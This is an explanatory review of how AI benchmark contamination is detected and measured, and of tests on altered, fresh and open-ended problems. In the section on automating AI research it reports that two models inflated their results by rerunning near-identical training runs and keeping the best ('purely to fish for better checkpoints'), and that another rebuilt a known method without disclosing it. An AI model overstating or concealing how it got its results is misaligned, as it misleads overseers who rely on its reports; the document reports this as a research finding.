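A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the texts in its training data. Auditors who can see these probabilities can check whether the model gives a test question a suspiciously high one. But some texts, such as nursery rhymes and legal boilerplate, are predictable even if the model wasn't trained on them. One method, called zlib after a compression program, corrects for this by taking into account how much the text can be compressed. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that unusual words get low probabilities unless the text was in the training data.

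Researchers usually report the accuracy of such methods as AUC, the probability that a method rates a random text from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such methods on models with known training data and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that a model goes through an enormous data set only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that it is often unclear what counts as in the data. As *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains, a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches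 the original.

Contamination is even harder to detect when it comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaRA* that these rewards depend on whole attempts rather than the probabilities of individual tokens, so those probabilities become an unreliable sign of contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods performed close to guessing for this stage. Both papers offer better methods, but LaRA's requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

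One test based on probabilities does guarantee a limit on false positives. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes how Oren and colleagues compared the probability a model gave a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gave them in shuffled orders. If the model never saw the published file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to get the highest probability. If an auditor tries 99 random shuffles, this will happen by chance only once in 100 times. However, the test can't detect questions that reached the training data one at a time, in no particular order.

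### Questioning a model from outside

Companies that sell access to their models usually reveal few or no probabilities the models assign to words, so outside auditors must work from the text of the answers. Reddy and Karmakar hid either a word in an MMLU question or one of its wrong answer options and asked six models to fill the gap. On average, the models filled in the exact word or at least half of the missing option for 72.5% of the 513 questions. The web search gave 13.8% for the same questions.

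The higher figure probably overestimates memorisation by a lot, because Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with a guesser who picks words at random, and anyone who knows the subject can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced a wrong option exactly in only 14% of cases, which is better evidence of memorisation, though some wrong options are easy to guess too. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is odd. It partly reconstructed 77% of the options but never got an option or a word exactly right, and it answered only 29% of a further set of MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A scoring script that misread the model's answers would be a simpler explanation than the unusual kind of memorisation that Reddy and Karmakar see in this.

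Developers also audit one another's models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about a benchmark of real software bugs. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the task description word for word. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, and has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The examples show that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but not how much this raised their scores.

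In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, options and reference answer all matched the test, apart from spacing and capital letters.

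By this strict measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Such matches have few plausible explanations other than that the questions were in the training data. WinoGrande, a test whose sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, is an exception. All four models in the study reproduced 13% to 14% of it, probably because a model given one sentence of a pair can produce the other without having been trained on it.

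Qin and colleagues also repeated an audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that works as an agent. In 9 of 63 computing tasks, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests used to grade its work. An older version, Kimi K3, did so in one task.

In November 2026, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues published a more systematic method in *Uncovering the Tells*. They give a model the beginning of a document and ask for the next token. They then repeat the request with extracts from three similar documents placed before the document, and record whether the extracts correct a wrong prediction or make a right one wrong.

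Adding similar documents to a model's context mostly improves its predictions of a document that was not in its training data. Without context, the model gets many of the words in an unfamiliar patent wrong, and similar patents help it predict the terms and phrases. If the model has memorised the document, it already predicts many words correctly, so context has fewer errors to correct and more correct predictions to spoil. The other documents contain different wordings, which make the model less likely to predict the exact wording it memorised. In one patent from a model's training data, context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a patent that was not in the training data, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1. The contamination score is the share of changes that were for the worse, which is 85% for the first patent and 9% for the second.

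The earlier *ReCaLL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used added context, but it needed the model's probabilities. Lau and colleagues need only the model's predictions, but they need many because context changes only about one prediction in ten. To limit the number of requests, they test 16 tokens per document, chosen from wording that the document shares with the context, which takes at most 3,200 requests for 100 documents.

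On 11 open base models with known training data, the method distinguished data sets the models had trained on from those they had not, with a mean AUC of 0.952. The AUCs of methods that use probabilities ranged from 0.585 for plain likelihood to 0.961 for the best one. For single documents, the new method's AUC was only about 0.74, so it is much better at detecting that a model has trained on a benchmark than at identifying which questions the model has seen. All the unseen data sets were newer than the models, so the method may partly have responded to new topics and styles.

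The method worked poorly on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not score clearly higher on older data, which they had probably seen, than on data from 2026. None of the five models scored higher on MMLU than on the new data, even though MMLU is among the most widely copied benchmarks. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict ordinary text so well that context changes too few of their predictions for the method to work. The method also requires a provider to let users write the start of the model's reply, and some providers no longer allow this for their newer models.

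### How much contamination adds to a score

*LeakScale* (2026) argues that an audit needs evidence that a model saw the test and an estimate of how much this changed its score. Qin and colleagues estimate the change by counting every leaked item as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last of the four models, but lowers DeepSeek's by only 1.5 points.

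This adjustment is too harsh to estimate ability, because a model could have solved some leaked questions without help. In the example at the start of this section, it would give a score of 48%, although the model answers 60% of clean questions correctly. The change in ranking may also be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a reanalysis of results for 47 public models. The two findings are compatible, because the order changes only if some models gain much more from contamination than others.

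Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of training on semantic duplicates. They split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark as a control. For MuSR, which consists of murder mysteries, the control was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. ZebraLogic's control was ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and MBPP's was HumanEval.

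| Accuracy | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half, no extra training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Other half, after exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Other half, after semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Control, no extra training | 28.3% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| Control, after semantic duplicates | 28.3–29.8% | 49.3–50.7% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on semantic duplicates of some mysteries improved performance on the others as much as training on exact copies did, while the control score barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning gains that extend to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on examples that were only similar to the test items didn't produce such gains.

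They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples in the Olmo data were duplicates of any given MBPP item, so they took 10,000 training examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than a version trained without duplicates. The gains for two Qwen models were 9.9 and 11.4 points. Olmo's advantage was partly because the version without duplicates got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

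The evidence that duplicates raise scores is stronger than the evidence that the gains are shallow. Semantic duplicates didn't help on ZebraLogic, so only two benchmarks had gains that could transfer. For MBPP, the score on the control rose by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2 points gained on MBPP's own held-out items, which looks like better programming. The case for shallow generalisation therefore rests mainly on MuSR. Olmo's score on MuSR's control was close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the control was poorly suited to detecting a modest improvement, although one of the Qwen models did improve slightly on it.

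The "natural" rate is also realistic only for MBPP, whose beginner's exercises are of a kind found all over the web. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so for MuSR the experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries were as common in training data as exercises in flattening lists. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones might gain more or less from the same duplicates.

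Spiesberger and colleagues say their work shows that benchmark gains are confounded, not illusory. They warn that it could easily be misread as debunking what language models can do.

### What "held out" leaves open

The school publisher from earlier sections can truthfully say that it held out its 1,000 test problems from training. A parent might conclude that the model had to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, but holding out particular problems doesn't keep similar ones out of the training data. For every test problem about Maya's pencils, the training data could include a matching one about Omar's oranges.

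With a large language model, the statement can be even less informative, because developers who say they removed a benchmark from the training data have usually run filters like those that missed nearly all the semantic duplicates of MBPP. A developer could run these standard filters in good faith and still train on an equivalent of every test item. Even a test that its makers wrote in secret and never published may draw on published sources, which is called derivative contamination.

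Holding test questions out of the training data still prevents the crudest error, in which a model recites answers, as ERNIE did on HumanEval. It is also one of the conditions for the statistical guarantee on held-back questions.

More secrecy about test questions would not make the parent's conclusion true, and it has drawbacks. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tests make it harder for outsiders to verify results, while constantly changing tests make it harder to compare models over time. They propose publishing questions as a model's internal numbers, which other models could use to produce answers but could not learn from. Even if this kept the test questions out of training data, a model could still have been trained on thousands of similar ones.

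### When practice is contamination

Practising parking before a driving test builds a skill that the test is meant to measure. A learner driver may also pass by finding out the examiner's route and memorising every turn, which doesn't build such a skill.

For Angulo and colleagues, whether training has contaminated a benchmark depends on what ability someone claims the score shows, so a benchmark contaminated for one purpose can still be good for others. If a publisher claims that its model solves school word problems, training it on thousands of them is ordinary teaching. If the publisher claims that the model can reason through unfamiliar problems, the same training weakens the claim, because the model may have reached the answers by recognising a template.

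These audits set no threshold for when a pattern is too familiar. Instead, evaluators should decide before scoring which changes to a question, such as new names or numbers, leave the tested ability intact. They should then report scores on both the original and changed versions. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model depends on the familiar pattern.

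Some evidence suggests that training on published practice questions affects scores differently from training on leaked test questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compares accuracy on original test questions with accuracy on rewordings, after correcting for how models without the extra training handle the two. Models trained on leaked test questions did 18.7 points better on the originals than on the rewordings. Models trained only on the practice questions published for this purpose did 1.2 points worse on the originals, which is indistinguishable from no effect. However, there were only two such models, and they could still depend on the questions' template, because the comparison only tests for an advantage on the exact wording.

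Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the stronger objection that developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training if they can bring every common task into the training data. They accept that such models could be very useful, but want developers to say openly that they are taking this approach. This seems right. A shop that uses a model to answer routine customer emails loses nothing if the model was trained on many similar ones, but that training matters a great deal to someone who reads the model's test score as a sign of how it will perform in an unforeseen emergency.

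### What an audit that finds nothing shows

If a search for 13-word sequences shared by the test questions and the training data finds no matches, it rules out exact copies in the data searched but provides almost no evidence about reworded questions. A base model's failure to recite any test questions is even weaker evidence that the training data didn't contain them, because the model may have learned from questions it doesn't reproduce. Qin and colleagues state that zero matches don't establish that the training data were clean.

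Opoku and Banahene measured how much of the effect of leaked questions an audit can miss. Their method compares a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question with its accuracy on two new wordings that keep the same numbers and answer. To test this kind of comparison, they trained four models on 100 published questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training raised accuracy by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The audit detects only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 50% to 113%, and the audit might detect none of the effect.

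They then audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge. None showed an advantage on the published wording that met their criteria. But those criteria are so strict that the audit would flag a true ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time. Suppose the audit never flags a clean model, and an auditor starts with a 50% estimate that a model has a ten-point advantage. After an audit that finds nothing, that estimate should still be at least 47%.

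The range of values the audit left open is more informative than its verdict. For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, any advantage on the published wording was probably no more than about five points. However, this limits only the visible part of the effect. If 76% of the effect were invisible in these models too, a visible advantage of five points would correspond to a total gain of about 21 points.

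## Tests on altered and freshly made problems

At best, an audit can show that a model hasn't seen certain questions. To test how well it handles unseen questions, researchers have to create them. They may alter a published question, write problems in secret, ask about events that haven't happened yet, invent games or assign real work. What a good score means depends on which method they use.

### Old questions with new details

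For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, into templates. In a template for Maya's problem, a program would replace the name and the numbers 3, 12 and 8, and the same formula would always give the right answer. The researchers made 50 versions of each question so that they could compare scores on sets of problems that a teacher would consider equivalent.

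Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions of the school maths problems, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. The strongest models were barely affected, and GPT-4o scored about 95% both before and after. This is evidence against the view that GPT-4o was retrieving stored answers to familiar questions, because those answers would have been wrong once the numbers changed.

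Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. On questions like this, GPT-4o scored 63% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 77%. The largest drop for any model was about 65 points.

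Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems resembling those in GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals on the share that people could solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the revised version, and the leading models showed hardly any drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. But even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so memorisation explained only part of their GSM8K scores.

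### When a drop shows memorisation

The matching in GSM1k matters because an altered problem may simply be harder. If Maya buys 37 boxes of 86 pencils, a pupil who has never seen either version will make more mistakes than with 3 boxes of 12. One remedy is to give both versions to a comparison model that has not trained on the originals. If o and a are the tested model's scores on the original and altered questions, and o₀ and a₀ are the comparison model's, then

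(o − a) − (o₀ − a₀)

estimates the part of the drop that familiarity explains. For a model that falls from 90% to 80% when the comparison model falls from 70% to 64%, that part is 4 points of the 10. The estimate assumes that extra difficulty costs both models the same number of points, which is doubtful when one of them is close to 100%.

Wrong answers can also suggest why a model failed. If the numbers have changed but the model still gives 28, the answer to Maya's original problem, it has probably recognised the question. If it gives 3,175 instead of 3,174 for the 37 boxes of 86 pencils, less 8, it has probably made an arithmetic error.

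The kiwi problem is a poor test for memorised answers, because the extra clause doesn't change the answer, and a model that had memorised the answer to the original problem would still get it right. The error suggests a learned habit instead. School problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so pupils and models learn to use every number they see. This is a failure under new conditions, in the sense used in the first section. It matters for anyone who wants a model to read customers' emails, which often include irrelevant details.

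*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered each of 279 hard competition problems in two ways, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it didn't. On the second kind, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some errors came from applying the old method anyway. Others are what one would expect from harder problems, and the drop alone doesn't show how many errors came from each cause. The cause of errors is similarly hard to identify when puzzles are made longer, as the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) showed.

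Changing only the constants can still lower accuracy when the problems are hard enough. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), o1-preview solved 42% of problems from an American university competition, but its accuracy fell by almost 20 points when researchers altered variables and constants in a subset of them. Software benchmarks show a related effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models guessed which file contained a bug from the bug's description alone. They succeeded far more often for projects in a well-known benchmark than for other projects. Some of that gap may come from ordinary knowledge of famous software, which a human programmer would also have.

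There is less evidence on newer models. Opoku and Banahene's 2026 audit of five open models found that they did not do clearly better on problems as published than on altered versions, although it would usually have missed a ten-point advantage. It is therefore reasonable to think that changing names and numbers no longer lowers strong models' scores on school maths, but this may not be true of every subject.

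### Fresh and hidden questions

A contest held after a model's training cutoff gives researchers a free set of new questions. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took days. A year later, according to Margondai and colleagues, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The problems could not have leaked into its training data, but Olympiad problems have a recognisable style, and contestants train for years on old ones. A medal is therefore excellent evidence that a person or model can solve new problems of a known type.

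The First Proof Project, run by mathematicians, uses less familiar problems. According to First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems from their own research, with proofs of at most 12 pages that they had not made public. The editors chose ten and gave each AI system one attempt per problem in October 2026. About 30 referees then judged the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. They marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a system could lose marks for a correct proof that failed to credit known work. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to submit answers to some problems. Ordinary scoring would count these as failures, but a mathematician would much prefer no answer to a false proof.

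Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right on the second batch, in June 2026. With only ten problems, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if the problems were a random sample of research mathematics, which they aren't. The ‘C–’ in the title is also misleading, because most professional mathematicians would probably do badly on problems like these outside their own speciality.

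A third party can also keep questions fresh by holding them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, called AITE, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute data and tasks that NIST uses to test leading models, and developers can submit models for testing on data they never see. The first tests are for models that handle images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases.

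Keeping test data hidden prevents the most obvious form of contamination, but not the derivative kind. Detailed results from repeated submissions could also give clues about the answers. NIST warns that, with so few data sets at the start, nobody should assume that results predict performance across all real uses. Regulators need this caution because a genomics test covers only genomics, even when its answers are hidden.

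Even when a test's questions are kept private, much of its material can be familiar to a model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 companies' annual reports. The questions and reference answers were not on the web before publication. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for people. But the reports, mostly from 2021 to 2023, were already public, and the same six questions, such as one about total revenue, recur for every company. This makes distributional contamination likely even if no model ever saw a test item. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models' scores exclude cases in which the search software failed to find the right passage, whereas people had to find it themselves.

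### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

When a test question is about next month, a model can't have memorised the answer and a careless developer can't have trained on it. Forecasting therefore guards against leaked answers better than any of the other tests, but the testers have to wait for the results.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between automated forecasters, which it calls bots, and professionals whom it picks for their record. A typical question from early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. To compare the two teams on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates

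100 × ln(b/p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what then happened. A score of 0 means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average scores since the series began.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
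| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving 41% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 50%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 49.9%. Wilson finds the summer difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but the figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better. They do rule out a gap like the one in 2025.

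The tie is between teams. When ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten, so an ordinary user with an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect the results of the best ten.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion using a different method, its ForecastBench benchmark. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. Many of those questions concern one-off events, for which past data are less helpful. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in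 2024, and comparing them with newer systems relies on a statistical extrapolation that the institute says becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. This is a reasonable objection to results on ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters see the market price and could do well by staying close to it. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in all of Metaculus's contests. That fairly describes most results up to mid-2025, but not those of either 2026 season.

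Forecasting questions have new answers, but they are mostly of familiar kinds. In the spring tournament, about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, so a forecaster who knows that change is usually slow has an advantage. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions and asks how quickly this success declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to test because if the condition never comes true, nobody finds out what would have followed.

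### Puzzles with unstated rules

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something it has not practised. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with blue, or to continue a line until it meets a wall. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Guessing is hopeless, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles hidden, so developers can practise the format but not the hidden puzzles' rules.

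ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grid puzzles of the original ARC-AGI but requires solvers to combine rules or apply them differently in different places. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions.

| Version | Score | System |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 87.2% | Frieder's system with an open model, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
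| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Language models scored poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December. On ARC-AGI-2, leading systems initially scored below 5%. Scores fell partly because the makers looked for puzzles that existing models failed. But if o3's success had reflected a general ability to infer unstated rules, a change within the same format should not have lowered scores so much. A test of this kind is therefore most informative just after its release, before developers have had time to study it.

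Human scores depend on whether one counts individual attempts or a group's combined results. Margondai and colleagues report that essentially every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by someone, but that only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. A system that scores 87% therefore does much better than the typical attempt but worse than a panel of people who can each try. The same paper presents ARC-AGI-2 as durable evidence that people keep a sharp advantage when familiarity can't help, but it cites AI scores from 2025 that later systems have surpassed.

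Other games show whether a model improves with practice, which a test with one attempt per item can't measure. Epoch AI has models play Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative board game, ten times. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better over the ten games. Published games are more familiar than they look, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Each run is a new item because the cards differ, but players have written a great deal online about how to win. Improvement over ten plays is closer to what people mean by adapting than winning a new run is, because it depends on what the model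 learned during the test.

### Work without an answer key

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of Epoch, tested whether a model could make a discovery of its own. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch judged the results against SDPO, a human invention published after the models' training data ended. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

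Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong existing method, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have adapted techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones, which Fable 5 wrote in its working notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will look about 1.5 points better, on average, than the method is. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the models' ability to discover something new, so the score depended on people checking the work.

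Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about novelty. It used only one invention, and a successful one, since researchers seldom publish methods that failed. Most human researchers with the same task and budget would probably also fall short of SDPO. The experiment also soon became a weaker test of novelty, because newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without disclosing it, but still did not match the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. This means the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 can't be due only to the problem being new to them.

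In the October round of Epoch's other study, six models tried 11 everyday tasks from Epoch's staff, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong tested newer models against the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

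The October results showed the opposite mismatch, with GPT-6 Astra scoring above Fable 5.1 on the index but only level with it on the tasks. An index can put two models in the wrong order for a particular job, and a different set of jobs produces a different order again. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poor at software engineering. Epoch's 17-point gap also comes from only 11 tasks, so it could depend heavily on two or three of them.

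Hong and colleagues offer reasons why models perform differently on benchmarks and at real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, their makers often choose items to distinguish AI models from one another rather than to compare them with people, and developers sometimes train for them. These reasons apply even when the work is familiar. Designing a chart, for example, is a familiar task, but it has no answer key, and a model has to find the relevant context before it can start.

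### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and what it does on open-ended ones. Together, the AI proofs of 2026 and Epoch's results make the idea plausible. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also makes it plausible. It argues that benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. In its two case studies of open-ended research, agents did all the engineering on unpublished questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

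These findings establish that a gap exists, but it is harder to say whether it is growing, because performance on open-ended tasks is rising quickly too. When one of Epoch's researchers first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The top score on Epoch's work tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November 2026, though the two scores are comparable only if the marking stayed the same. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and are "getting harder to ...", which makes any claim about the trend less certain in both directions.

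The answer also depends on how success rates are compared. Suppose that success on verifiable tasks rises from 50% to 95%, and on open-ended tasks from 20% to 65%. The gap stays at 30 percentage points, but the ratio of success rates falls from 2.5 to about 1.5, and the ratio of odds (successes per failure) rises from 4 to about 10. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right on some such measure, but the tests so far haven't tracked both kinds of task on a common scale for long enough to show it.

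### Which designs agree

| Design | Sense of "new" it can test | Recent results |
|---|---|---|
| Changed names and numbers | New items | Little effect on strong models in school maths |
| Irrelevant details, changed methods | New conditions | Clear drops in models up to early 2025 |
| Contests, hidden tests and forecasts | New items, with little or no chance of leaked answers | Level with very good people, or close |
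| ARC-AGI | New rules in a format that developers know | At or above typical human scores |
| Open-ended work | A mixture of newness, missing context and unclear goals | Below professional standard |

Tests on new items as varied as rewritten school problems, Olympiads and forecasts all indicate that the best systems do not depend on having seen the answers. Each of these results is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only repeat its training data.

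ARC-AGI supports a more limited claim about new kinds of task, because each version became easier once developers knew what to expect. Maya's teacher could still invent a game in a format that no developer has thought of. First Proof comes closest to testing models on unsolved problems, but its editors choose only problems that a person has already solved in 12 pages or fewer.

Open-ended work is the exception, and it is also what many members of the public have in mind when they hear that AI can handle something new. GPT-6 Astra struggled with a method it had already seen, and the models had trouble with everyday tasks at Epoch. These results suggest that much of the shortfall on open-ended work would remain even if nothing about the work were new, though it is easy to mistake for an inability to cope with novelty.

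## Public claims about new results and what became of them

Few people outside the field read test results. They are more likely to hear about a single striking event, such as an AI passing a law exam, solving a famous problem or driving into a construction zone. In several such cases, later checks have made the AI look more or less capable than it first seemed.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. The top-10% claim startled lawyers, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

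A percentile depends on the comparison group, and OpenAI didn't say which group it used. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the figure and found a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois that puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. The median Illinois score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median.

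| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile, instead of the 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. VnExpress reports that those researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

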